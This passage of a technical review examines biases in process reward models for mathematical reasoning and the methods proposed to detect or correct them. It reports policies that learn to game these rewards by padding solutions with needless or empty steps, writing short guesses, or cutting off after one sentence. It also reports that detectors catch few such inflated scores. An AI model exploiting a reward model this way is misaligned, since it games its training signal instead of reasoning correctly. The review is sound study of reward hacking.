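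| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46 | 72 → 70 | 15 → 14 |

The PRM helped the ordinary models in all 12 comparisons. With the reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons, mostly by less than three points. In the ninth it rose by 17.5 points, about as much as the eight falls combined, which doesn't fit Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that the PRM consistently fails to help reasoning models. The resulting accuracy also exceeds the share of problems (32%) on which at least one of four unguided attempts was right, which happened nowhere else in the table. The result may be an error or a real exception, and only repeating the experiment could show which.

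To find out what the PRM was responding to, Dontsov and colleagues first used linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the PRM's score from its internal activity at individual layers. For text from ordinary models, the probes predicted almost nothing from the early layers and became accurate only in the second half of the network. For text from reasoning models, the probe at the second layer explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly carry information about individual words and punctuation, so this suggests that surface features can predict much of the variation in those scores. It doesn't show that the PRM relies on these features, because they may only correlate with what it does use.

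Dontsov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with about 60 active at a time. In a middle layer, they found 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical expressions, terms or phrasing, and the other 40 responded to spacing, special characters, punctuation and similar details.

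The 80% figure is easy to misread because Dontsov's team chose features that distinguish two kinds of text with the same mathematics but different layouts. It's not surprising that most of these features concern layout. The team also didn't test whether switching a feature off changes the PRM's score. A more direct test would be to rewrite reasoning-model steps in the layout of ordinary solutions and score them again. Exploration itself may also be part of the problem, because a PRM that marks down a false start can steer the search away from an idea that the model would have corrected.

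### Can a system flag inflated scores automatically?

Shihab and colleagues tried three ways of using Math-Shepherd's PRM to flag solutions they had padded with extra steps or reordered. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edited solution looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unedited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Padded solutions flagged | Reordered solutions flagged | Unedited solutions flagged | AUROC |
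|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM combined with a judging model | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Length normalisation | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

The combined method takes the lower of the PRM's score and a verdict of 1 or 0 from a judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It flags an edited solution if this lower score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. When the judge passes the solution, the method only checks whether the PRM's score rose by more than 10%. That happened to 22% of padded solutions and 33% of reordered ones in the main experiment, so the method couldn't have caught many more. When the judge fails the solution, the lower score is 0 and the method doesn't flag it, but a reward of 0 would already keep a policy from gaining from the edit.

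A detection rate of 19% is also low for practical use. If one solution in ten were padded and 5% of the rest were wrongly flagged, only about 30% of the flagged solutions would be padded.

Conformal abstention estimates the usual range of scores from 1,000 unedited solutions and treats scores outside it as unreliable. As Shihab and colleagues define it, the rule flags only unusually low scores, so it is not designed to catch inflated ones. Flagging unusually high scores too would not have helped much because, as they point out, the edited solutions' scores stay within the usual range. If editing raises a flawed solution's score from 0.3 to 0.7, the rule cannot distinguish it from any other solution with a score of 0.7.

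Length normalisation subtracts 0.02 from a solution's score for each step, then flags the solution if the corrected score rises by more than 10%. Shihab and colleagues write that this deals with added steps but can't address reordering, which leaves the length unchanged. In their own results, however, it flagged more of the reordered solutions than the padded ones, because two extra steps lower the corrected score by 0.04 and hide part of the rise that would trigger the flag. Subtracting a length penalty may be a reasonable way to correct a padded solution's score, but it is a poor way to detect the bias.

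The combined method and length normalisation also need the original solution for comparison. During training there is no original, because the policy writes the padded version directly.

### Three checks before training

Since no flag catches most inflated scores, developers need to test a PRM before they train a policy with it. It makes sense to check error rates first, then try paired edits, and finally do a short trial run.

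The error rates should be measured on solutions that the policy itself wrote, with step labels from people or from a judge whose labels people have audited. The FPR and FNR should be reported separately, as should results for steps that are true but unnecessary, because a policy can exploit those too. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves rather than a threshold, so comparing the average scores of correct, unnecessary and wrong steps also helps. This check measures how often the PRM is wrong today, but not which features cause the errors or how the PRM will score text that the policy hasn't learned to write yet. It can also miss rare weaknesses. If one wrong step in a hundred has a feature that causes the PRM to score it as correct, a sample of 200 wrong steps has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

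Comparing a solution's score before and after an edit can reveal which features bias a PRM. The developer needs both harmless and harmful edits, because Tiwari and colleagues found PRMs that barely reacted to rewording but missed damaged reasoning. The test should use the same aggregation rule as the training run and include solutions cut off after the opening sentence, since several policies learned to write these. Comparing each solution with its own edited version removes most of the variation between solutions. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.014. But people have to confirm that the harmless edits are harmless, and the test finds only the features that someone thought to edit. Optimising directly against a PRM's score can reveal weaknesses that natural text does not.

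A short trial run can reveal weaknesses in the PRM that the policy learns to exploit. The developer trains the policy on the PRM's scores and tracks the reward alongside accuracy on separate problems with known answers. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, that is a warning to stop. The policy should be able to solve these problems some of the time. Several hundred are needed, because even 500 leave a margin of error of about four percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

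A trial can end before some failures appear. One of the runs by Cheng and colleagues began to fail only at step 270. Final-answer accuracy is also a weak measure of the reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right answer contain a wrong step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking the steps in a sample of responses from the end of the trial would catch some of these errors and also test the PRM on the kind of text that its scores encourage.

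Accuracy can also rise when the reward is faulty. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier findings that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when their rewards are random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models do not. Improvement in a Qwen policy is therefore weak evidence for the PRM unless a second run with random rewards does clearly worse.

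## Does retraining the reward model remove its biases?

Retraining can reduce the bias it targets, but it can also introduce another. For example, a PRM trained to stop accepting wrong steps may reject more correct ones, and one trained to ignore length may favour solutions that are too short.

### Ranking a correct step above a wrong one

To reduce overcredit, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with a method they call PRISM. Ordinary training shows a PRM one step at a time and asks whether it is correct. PRISM shows it two possible next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same question and the same earlier steps. It then minimises

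loss = −ln σ(score of correct step − score of incorrect step)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, and the level of the scores makes no difference. Suppose the PRM scores the correct step 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy treats the 0.80 as a serious error and pushes it towards zero. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can do harm, because a wrong step with one slip at the end shares most of its reasoning with the correct step, and the PRM may learn to mark down that reasoning too. The pairwise loss only widens the gap of 0.05.

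The pairwise loss ignores the level of the scores. This is safe when a policy chooses between two next steps after the same opening, but less safe in Best-of-N or GRPO, which compare scores from different solutions. Suppose the PRM scores the correct step 0.90 and the wrong one 0.80 after one opening, and 0.60 and 0.30 after another. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but the wrong step in the first solution outscores the correct step in the second, and the pairwise loss does not correct this.

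PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root counts as a wrong next step if it comes before the simplifications that lead to it. This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels, so in nearly nine in ten pairs the wrong continuation is an out-of-order step rather than an actual mistake.

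A step moved earlier in a solution can still be true. Labelling it incorrect makes sense if the PRM should judge whether a step follows from the steps before it. But some moved steps do follow, because a capable solver can combine two lines of algebra into one. These steps are mislabelled, which teaches the PRM to reject valid shortcuts. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

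The last part of PRISM is a curriculum that starts with easy pairs, those in which the PRM already scores the correct step far above the wrong one. The gap between the two scores is 0.5 to 1 in the first round and 0.1 to 0.2 in the fourth. Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the wrong step scores higher, arguing that the PRM can't learn from such pairs reliably. PRISM therefore never trains directly on the worst cases of overcredit. The four rounds contain only 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs, and 12,000 of the 26,000 in the smaller set.

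### Better judgement or a stricter PRM?

The table shows what each part contributed on PRMBench.

| Training | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM (pairwise loss and curriculum, 132,000 pairs) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

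The curriculum made almost no difference on the small set. The moved steps helped a lot when the model was trained with the pairwise loss, but very little with cross-entropy. No run used the pairwise loss on all 132,000 pairs in random order, so the curriculum may have mattered more on the full set.

Every retrained model has a higher FNR than the original PRM, and PRISM's is three times the original. Raising the original PRM's threshold would also have reduced false positives and increased false negatives. If its scores for correct and incorrect steps followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to lower the FPR to 47.1% would make it reject about 13% of correct steps, almost exactly the same share as PRISM.

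The same estimate is less favorable to PRISM on a second model, ReasonEval-7B. Retraining lowered that model's FPR from 78.8% to 61.7% but raised its FNR from about 4% to 13.6%. Using a stricter threshold instead would have reached the same FPR with an FNR of 11% or 12%.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, and PRISM had the better trade-off between measured error rates across thresholds. So it probably ranks steps somewhat better, but the 22-point drop in the false positive rate greatly overstates the improvement.

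PRMBench scores by type of flaw suggest what PRISM learned. On soundness flaws, which include factual errors and contradictions, the score was 71.0 both before and after retraining. On simplicity flaws, it rose from 52.1 to 59.7, mainly because the score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0. Of all the flaws in the benchmark, circular reasoning most resembles a conclusion stated too early, which the moved steps train a PRM to reject. The unchanged soundness score could reflect a lower FPR offset by a higher FNR, but it is not evidence that PRISM detects false statements better.

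Agrawal and colleagues also offer a theorem that pairwise training lowers the FPR at any given rate of accepting correct steps. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps by some amount δ and lowers those of incorrect steps by the same amount. The conclusion follows immediately from this assumption, so the theorem adds little to it. The plot they cite in support shows only the scores of incorrect steps, and their error rates are evidence against the assumed rise for correct steps. If those scores had risen by δ, PRISM should reject fewer correct steps than the PRM trained with cross-entropy on the same pairs, but it rejects 12.7% of them, compared with 6.0% for the other PRM.

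### PRISM on ProcessBench and in training

PRISM brought no overall gain on ProcessBench, which uses mistakes that models made on their own. The table below compares the original PRM with PRISM after its third round, the last one reported. The published column headings appear to be swapped, since the figures match Zhang and colleagues' earlier results for this PRM only if the first column counts errors found. The table uses that reading.

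| Problem set | Errors found (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |

On the hardest of these sets, PRISM detects four percentage points more of the errors but also wrongly flags 13 points more of the error-free solutions. The same pattern appears on Omni-MATH, and the average F1 over all four sets falls from about 73 to 72. The paper's summary nevertheless reports a better F1 for PRISM across both benchmarks.

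The results for search are more favourable. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of up to 22% in guided search and 33% in Best-of-N, with especially large gains when a Llama model wrote the solutions. Their mathematics tests used AIME 2024 and only 100 problems from MATH-500, so individual points on the plots are quite uncertain, but the gains recur across two policy families and on programming problems. A PRM that scores every solution more strictly can still select better ones, because selection depends on the order of the scores.

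They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, once with each PRM as the source of reward.

| Benchmark | Trained with the original PRM (%) | Trained with PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16 | 42.53 |
| MATH-500 | 14.20 | 15.80 |
| AMC | 3.61 | 9.64 |
| Minerva | 6.25 | 5.88 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.04 | 4.00 |
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The GSM8K gain is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, although a second training run might have given a different gap. The other differences are small. The AMC percentages correspond to 3 and 8 problems out of 83, and the MATH-500 gain is 8 problems out of 500.

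The table has no row for the untrained policy, which matters because the scores in both columns are surprisingly low. Gao and colleagues measured 24.9% on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct before training it, which is higher than either policy here scored after training. That model is older and the same size, though it had already been tuned to follow instructions. Both runs may therefore have made the policy worse, with PRISM lowering its score less. Evaluating the starting model would settle the question.

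### Taking length out of the score

CoLD, by Zheng and colleagues, targets the preference for longer steps that they found by lengthening solutions. It replaces the PRM's score r with

corrected score = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × ℓ

Here ℓ is the step's length in tokens, b is the output of a second model called the bias estimator, and c and α are constants that the developer chooses. The last term is an ordinary length penalty. The estimator is included because token count does not fully measure wordiness, and the reward model may also give credit for redundant phrases or long transitions.

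Zheng and colleagues train the bias estimator, a language model with half a billion parameters, to produce outputs that correlate strongly with step length. To keep its output from depending on the mathematics, they shift the ID number of every input token by a random amount of up to five, which garbles the words but preserves the length. Without this noise, accuracy on MATH500 was two points lower.

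In the full method, the PRM and the estimator train together. The product r × σ(b) has to predict whether the step is correct, while an extra term penalises the PRM for any correlation between r and length. This penalty is stricter than the theory behind CoLD, which requires only that length not matter *once correctness is held fixed*. If correct steps in the training data are longer on average, an accurate PRM's scores will show some correlation with length, and the penalty will push it to score correct steps too low. Measuring the correlation separately among correct and incorrect steps would avoid this.

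The constant c also has an odd effect, which is easier to see after a little algebra:

corrected score = (r − c) × σ(b) − α × ℓ

If c is above 1, the bracket is always negative, so a higher wordiness estimate always lowers a step's score. If c is 0.7, a higher estimate raises the score of any step with a PRM score above 0.7. Suppose a short step has r = 0.90 and σ(b) = 0.5, a longer version has r = 0.95 and σ(b) = 0.7, and we ignore the small length penalty. With c = 1.1, the short version scores higher, at −0.100 against −0.105. With c = 0.7, the long version scores higher, at 0.175 against 0.100, which is a wider margin than before the correction. Zheng and colleagues got their best results at 1.1 for one policy and at 0.7 for another. They recommend 1.1 as a general setting, but the formula doesn't remove length bias at every value they tried.

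### How much of CoLD's gain comes from length?

In the main test, eight of the 16 candidate solutions to each problem were again lengthened copies. The table shows the results on MATH500 when Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean length of chosen solution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8 | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 43.2 | 495 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8 | 525 |
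| Penalty and estimator | 48.0 | 370 |
| Joint training without the penalty | 48.2 | 495 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2 | 313 |

The length penalty alone hardly helps. It lowered accuracy to 43.2% in this ablation and left it at 44.8% in the main results, and it changed the average score over MATH500 and the grade-school set GSM-Plus by no more than 0.3 points for any of three policies. The estimator alone did no better with Llama's solutions, yet the two together added more than three points. Nothing in the formula obviously explains this gain, so a replication would be useful.

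The drop from 556 tokens to 313 partly reflects the design of the test. Every long copy has a shorter original with the same reasoning, so a PRM can sharply cut the average length by choosing originals instead of copies. If the copies really are equivalent, this switch doesn't change accuracy. The rise in accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2% is more interesting because it must come from choosing different solutions.

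Full CoLD raised MATH500 accuracy less with the two weaker policies, from 37.0% to 37.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 30.4% to 31.4% for the other. With MetaMath-Mistral-7B, joint training did slightly worse than the penalty and estimator alone, which reached 38.6%. The ablation for that policy greatly overstates CoLD's gain because it lists the starting accuracy as 30.4%, which is the other policy's figure. The gains were larger again with newer models as policies, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

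CoLD doesn't seem to have weakened error detection. Its PRM averaged an F1 of 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for another PRM also trained on PRM800K from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The comparison doesn't include CoLD's own PRM before correction, so other differences in training could explain the gain. Zheng and colleagues also don't report the corrected PRM's false positive and false negative rates, which would show whether it now marks down correct steps for being long.

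They also used a corrected PRM as the reward for GRPO. In the plot, the resulting policy has higher accuracy on MATH500 and shorter responses than the one trained with the uncorrected PRM. Both changes are desirable, but the text gives no numbers and is inconsistent about which policy they trained, naming a mathematics model in one place and a general model in another.

### When the correction goes too far

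A length penalty large enough to outweigh the PRM's scores turns a preference for long steps into a preference for short ones. Zheng and colleagues varied α in the full method and got their best average results at 0.0001, which lowers a step's score by 0.01 per 100 tokens. At 0.1, the reduction is 10 per 100 tokens on a scale that otherwise spans about one, so length almost entirely determines the score. Accuracy on MATH500 with the Llama policy fell from 49.2% to 38.8%, well below the accuracy with the uncorrected PRM. On GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 45.5%.

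Corrections borrowed from reward models that score whole responses can also fail. Zheng and colleagues tried several, including one that estimates the length effect from responses of similar length and subtracts it. With the Llama policy, this method cut MATH500 accuracy from 44.8% to 39.0% and made the chosen solutions longer instead of shorter.

Fein and colleagues, who found that several newer whole-response reward models penalise length, tested a correction that works in either direction. They compared a model's internal activity on long correct answers with its activity on short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents length, and the correction removes that component from the model's activity before it computes a score:

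corrected activity = h − (p · h) p

where h is the activity and p is the length direction, scaled to length 1. The correction needs no retraining. It reduced the bias in an older model that favoured long answers and in newer ones that favoured short answers, without reducing accuracy on concise ones. A fixed penalty can't do both, since it always pushes towards shorter text.

The same technique reduced the models' dislike of hedged answers, but it also made them prefer hedging more often overall. This shift was largely appropriate, because the corrected models still preferred a direct answer on questions they judged correctly. The technique did not correct sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or a preference for or against the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues worked only with whole-response models, so it is unknown whether a PRM's length bias also lies along one removable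 direction.

### Training against an opponent

PRISM and CoLD both work from a fixed set of solutions, whereas *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) generates new mistakes as the PRM improves. It trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One copy, the generator, rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution to make it wrong, and the other, the PRM, judges the result. The generator's reward is 1 if the PRM accepts a wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

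Training alternates between the PRM and the generator, with five updates each. The PRM trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. The incorrect ones come from both current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of mistake. The even split also removes the imbalance between correct and incorrect labels, which makes it hard to tell how much of any gain comes from training against the generator.

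The generator's mistakes become subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Its odd numbers double after an odd roll, and its even numbers halve after an even roll. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly computed the probability after an odd first roll (2/6) and after an even one (1/6), then took their plain average, 1/4. Each calculation in that step is correct, but the average should be weighted because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The correct answer is 2/9.

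To test the PRM, Juneja and colleagues used it to guide four larger models, with up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other PRM, which was trained on data from a tree search, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their detailed results show smaller gains, with a plain average of 2.3 points over the five benchmarks and four models, and 3.1 points on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench is 5.2 points, so they may have named the wrong benchmark. They also print one average for the tree-search PRM that is about seven points too low. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new PRM matched the tree-search PRM or scored slightly below it with each of the four models.

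As a reward for GRPO, the adversarially trained PRM did better. Unlike the PRISM experiment, this one includes the untrained policy, Gemma-3-12B.

| Reward | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| Final answer and tree-search PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Final answer and adversarial PRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

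This is some of the best evidence that a retrained PRM can improve a policy. It is also a little surprising, because the process reward was the sum of the PRM's scores over all steps, and summing led other policies to write needless steps. The reward for the final answer and a KL penalty may have prevented this, or the run may have ended before it began. Juneja and colleagues don't report how long the responses became.

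They also give no FPR or FNR. A plot for part of PRM800K shows their PRM ahead of the others on both precision and recall, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from being stricter. It would still be useful to know how often it rejects correct steps, because its training may cause such errors. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution, using symbolic algebra, sample calculations and similar checks. A valid step that takes a different route might fail the comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

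The same program limits which weaknesses the opponent can expose, because it requires a rewritten step to be between half and twice the length of the original and similar to it in wording and meaning. These requirements keep the mistakes realistic, but they exclude nearly everything that policies wrote when they exploited PRMs, such as empty headings, "Thank you" and a single promise to solve the problem. Retraining a PRM against an opponent that could write such steps might fix the weaknesses that did the most damage in policy training.

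The PRM also misses some mathematical mistakes. It accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate in sign with every term, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator is too weak to produce errors about the conditions of a theorem. If so, adversarial training has mainly confined overcredit to mistakes that the generator can't produce, rather than removing it. In a further test, larger models helped, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the PRM, which fits this explanation.

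Their theory doesn't rule out such gaps either. They prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and that an idealised version of the training converges to it. The proof applies to strategies rather than the weights of a neural network, and they don't claim to have found the equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the PRM would be well suited only to this generator.

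### Do generative PRMs have fewer biases?

Writing an analysis might help a generative PRM notice a plausible-looking mistake that a model that outputs only a number would miss. The error rates that Agrawal and colleagues measured on PRMBench give this idea limited support.

| PRM | Type | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | Discriminative | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| PRISM | Discriminative | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |
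| ThinkPRM-7B | Generative | 49.1 | 16.7 | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative | 26.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

Both generative models accept fewer wrong steps than the original Qwen PRM, but they also reject far more correct ones. PRISM makes fewer errors of both kinds than ThinkPRM without writing any analysis. The bell-curve estimate suggests that the Qwen PRM would reject about 12% of correct steps if its threshold were strict enough to match ThinkPRM's FPR. To match GenPRM's FPR, it would reject a little under 30%, compared with GenPRM's 48%. On these figures, the generative models are stricter but no better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. The figures come from one benchmark, however, and a generative PRM's verdict can depend on the prompt and on how much analysis it is allowed to write.

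Almost nothing is known about whether generative PRMs respond to length, padding or the order of steps. The closest evidence comes from Shihab and colleagues, who tested a Llama judge and found that its grades lost almost none of their correlation with correctness after any edit. But a pass-or-fail grade changes only when an edit reverses the verdict, so it can miss smaller shifts that a finer-grained score would show.

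Having a model write out its checks doesn't reliably stop it from giving flawed reasoning too much credit. QwQ-32B reasoned at length about its own solutions to one hard problem and still accepted most of the wrong ones. A judge prone to the same mistake as the policy can repeat it in its analysis and then accept it as correct. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that their pairwise loss would also suit generative PRMs, but they tested it only on discriminative ones.

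## Can the training method limit the damage from a biased reward model?

Retraining a PRM removes only some of its biases, so several groups left the PRM unchanged and changed how training uses its scores. Their methods can stop a policy from gaining reward by adding steps, and some ensure that a wrong answer never gets more reward than a right one. But none can correct a PRM that scores a wrong step as highly as a right one.

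### Crediting only the worst step

Summing step scores encourages a policy to write more steps, so Cheng and colleagues used the lowest score instead, in a method they call PURE. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng's team multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

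rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how much larger. As T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight and the weighted sum becomes the lowest score. When T is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the sum is close to the mean.

Temperature matters in the earlier GRPO example, which had a group of two responses. The correct response had step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong one had five restatements scored 0.9 each, followed by an error scored 0.5.

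| Temperature | Correct response: total | Wrong response: total |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the minimum) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (Cheng's setting) | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Very large (the mean) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

At low temperatures, the correct response has the higher total. If each response's baseline is the other's total, the opening of the correct response gets an advantage of +0.10 and the opening of the wrong one gets −0.10, compared with −0.45 and +0.45 when the normalised scores were summed. Padding still helps a little at a temperature of 0.1, because each restatement takes a small share of the weight, but the wrong response would need 26 restatements to overtake the correct one, compared with only four under the normalised sum.

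In the runs described earlier, training on PRM scores alone under this rule needed about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of training on final answers. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the PRM-only version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%, the same as with the answer reward. Adding a few answer rewards raised accuracy further. The rule also worked with several ways of computing advantages, including those of PPO and GRPO, and the runs looked similar for the first 150 steps.

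Using the minimum score doesn't help when the PRM scores the error itself too high. If the PRM had scored the error 0.9 instead of 0.5, the wrong response's lowest score would have been 0.9, above the correct response's 0.6.

Long correct solutions are also more likely to get a low reward, because a single false negative sets the reward for the whole response. If errors are independent, a correct 20-step solution has about a 58% chance of containing at least one rejected step at the Qwen PRM's per-step FNR of 4.3%, and about a 93% chance at PRISM's 12.7%. A PRM retrained to accept fewer wrong steps may therefore work less well with this rule.

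### Keeping the total bounded

Gao and colleagues had tried two other remedies in October 2024, after their policy learned to collect reward from well over a hundred needless steps. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, Clip gives a step that scores 0.95 a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.20 a reward of −0.70, so extra steps can no longer raise the total. It also removes every difference between scores above the threshold, including differences due to length or tone. Like the minimum, though, it favors solutions with fewer steps.

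The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a response with K steps, step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁, the second-to-last step earns its own score, and the last step earns no process reward because the answer check already covers it. When we add up the rewards from step k onwards, each score after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_K₋₁ = rₖ

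The process reward for a whole response is therefore the first step's score, which is at most 1. A right answer adds 5 points, so a response could earn at most 6, compared with the 146 that one padded response had earned before.

Each step's return now includes its own score but no later ones, so a small preference for a writing style can't build up over the rest of the response, though it still affects the step itself. PPO also still somewhat favors delaying the answer, because writing one more well-scored step has a process return of up to 1, while giving the answer has a process return of zero. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no step's process return can then exceed zero.

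The table shows how often Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved MATH problems after training, both with its single most likely response and with a randomly sampled one.

| Reward | Most likely response (%) | Sampled response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each figure has a margin of about 1.3 points. Both remedies clearly prevented the collapse to 11.2% that the raw scores had caused. It is less certain whether the PRM then added anything, though all three versions did slightly better on sampled responses. Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and length normalisation, on artificially padded solutions. With either one, a repetitive solution could still receive more reward than the original.

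### Why adding an answer reward may not be enough

*VeriGate* (2026) describes the central problem as adding process supervision to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer-based rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why the obvious solution, adding the two rewards together, can fail even when both measure something useful.

Suppose a policy can attempt a hard problem, which earns 1 point 30% of the time, or write a short guess, which always earns 1 point for brevity. If both rewards count equally, guessing earns more than three times as many points on average. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one decision and averaged updates, GRPO leads the policy to the easier reward wherever it starts.

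They then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with and without an extra reward for responses under 200 tokens. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model solved 63% of held-out problems in at least one of four attempts. When the two rewards were added together, it guessed without showing any reasoning, in about nine tokens, and solved 22%. When the length reward applied only to correct answers, it solved 58%, and its responses were 44% shorter than with the answer reward alone.

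Giving the extra reward a small weight did not reliably limit the damage. In another test, which rewarded any negative final answer, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 62% of the problems with a weight of 0.1, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4%. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when every response is wrong, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

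Neither extra reward was a PRM score. PRM scores are somewhat related to correctness, so the conflict should usually be milder, but policies have learned to produce empty steps just as easily as short guesses.

### Counting the reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested the same idea with a learned reward for reasoning. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO. Their reward is

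reward = format + answer + (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × reasoning score

The format and answer terms are each 0 or 1. The reasoning score lies between 0 and 1 and rates the reasoning as a whole, so the model that produces it isn't strictly a PRM. To train this model, Fan's team had a language model write solutions to programming problems and then improve or damage the reasoning. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

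In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write code. Its average over four sets of programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with format and answer rewards, and 58.5% when a reasoning score was also added, but only when the answer was right. Adding the reasoning score to every response worked less well. The score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the model's performance stalled.

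The same method also helped in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% over three benchmarks with this method and 48.0% with the answer reward. Nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is two problems out of 30. Both policies scored 83.0% on MATH500.

This rule prevents a reasoning score from lifting a wrong answer above a right one. If every answer in a group is wrong, the reasoning scores have no effect, so a confident tone can't drive the update on a question the policy never solves. But if every answer is right, as on easy questions, GRPO still magnifies tiny differences between the reasoning scores. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because under ordinary GRPO the policy learns nothing from such a group. These groups become more common as the policy improves, and training on them helps only if the differences in score reflect better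 reasoning.

A false negative can still penalize a correct response. For example, a group might have three right answers, with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and one wrong answer. Without the format term, the rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 and 0, with a mean of 1.225. The third response falls below the mean, so it has a negative advantage even though its answer is right.

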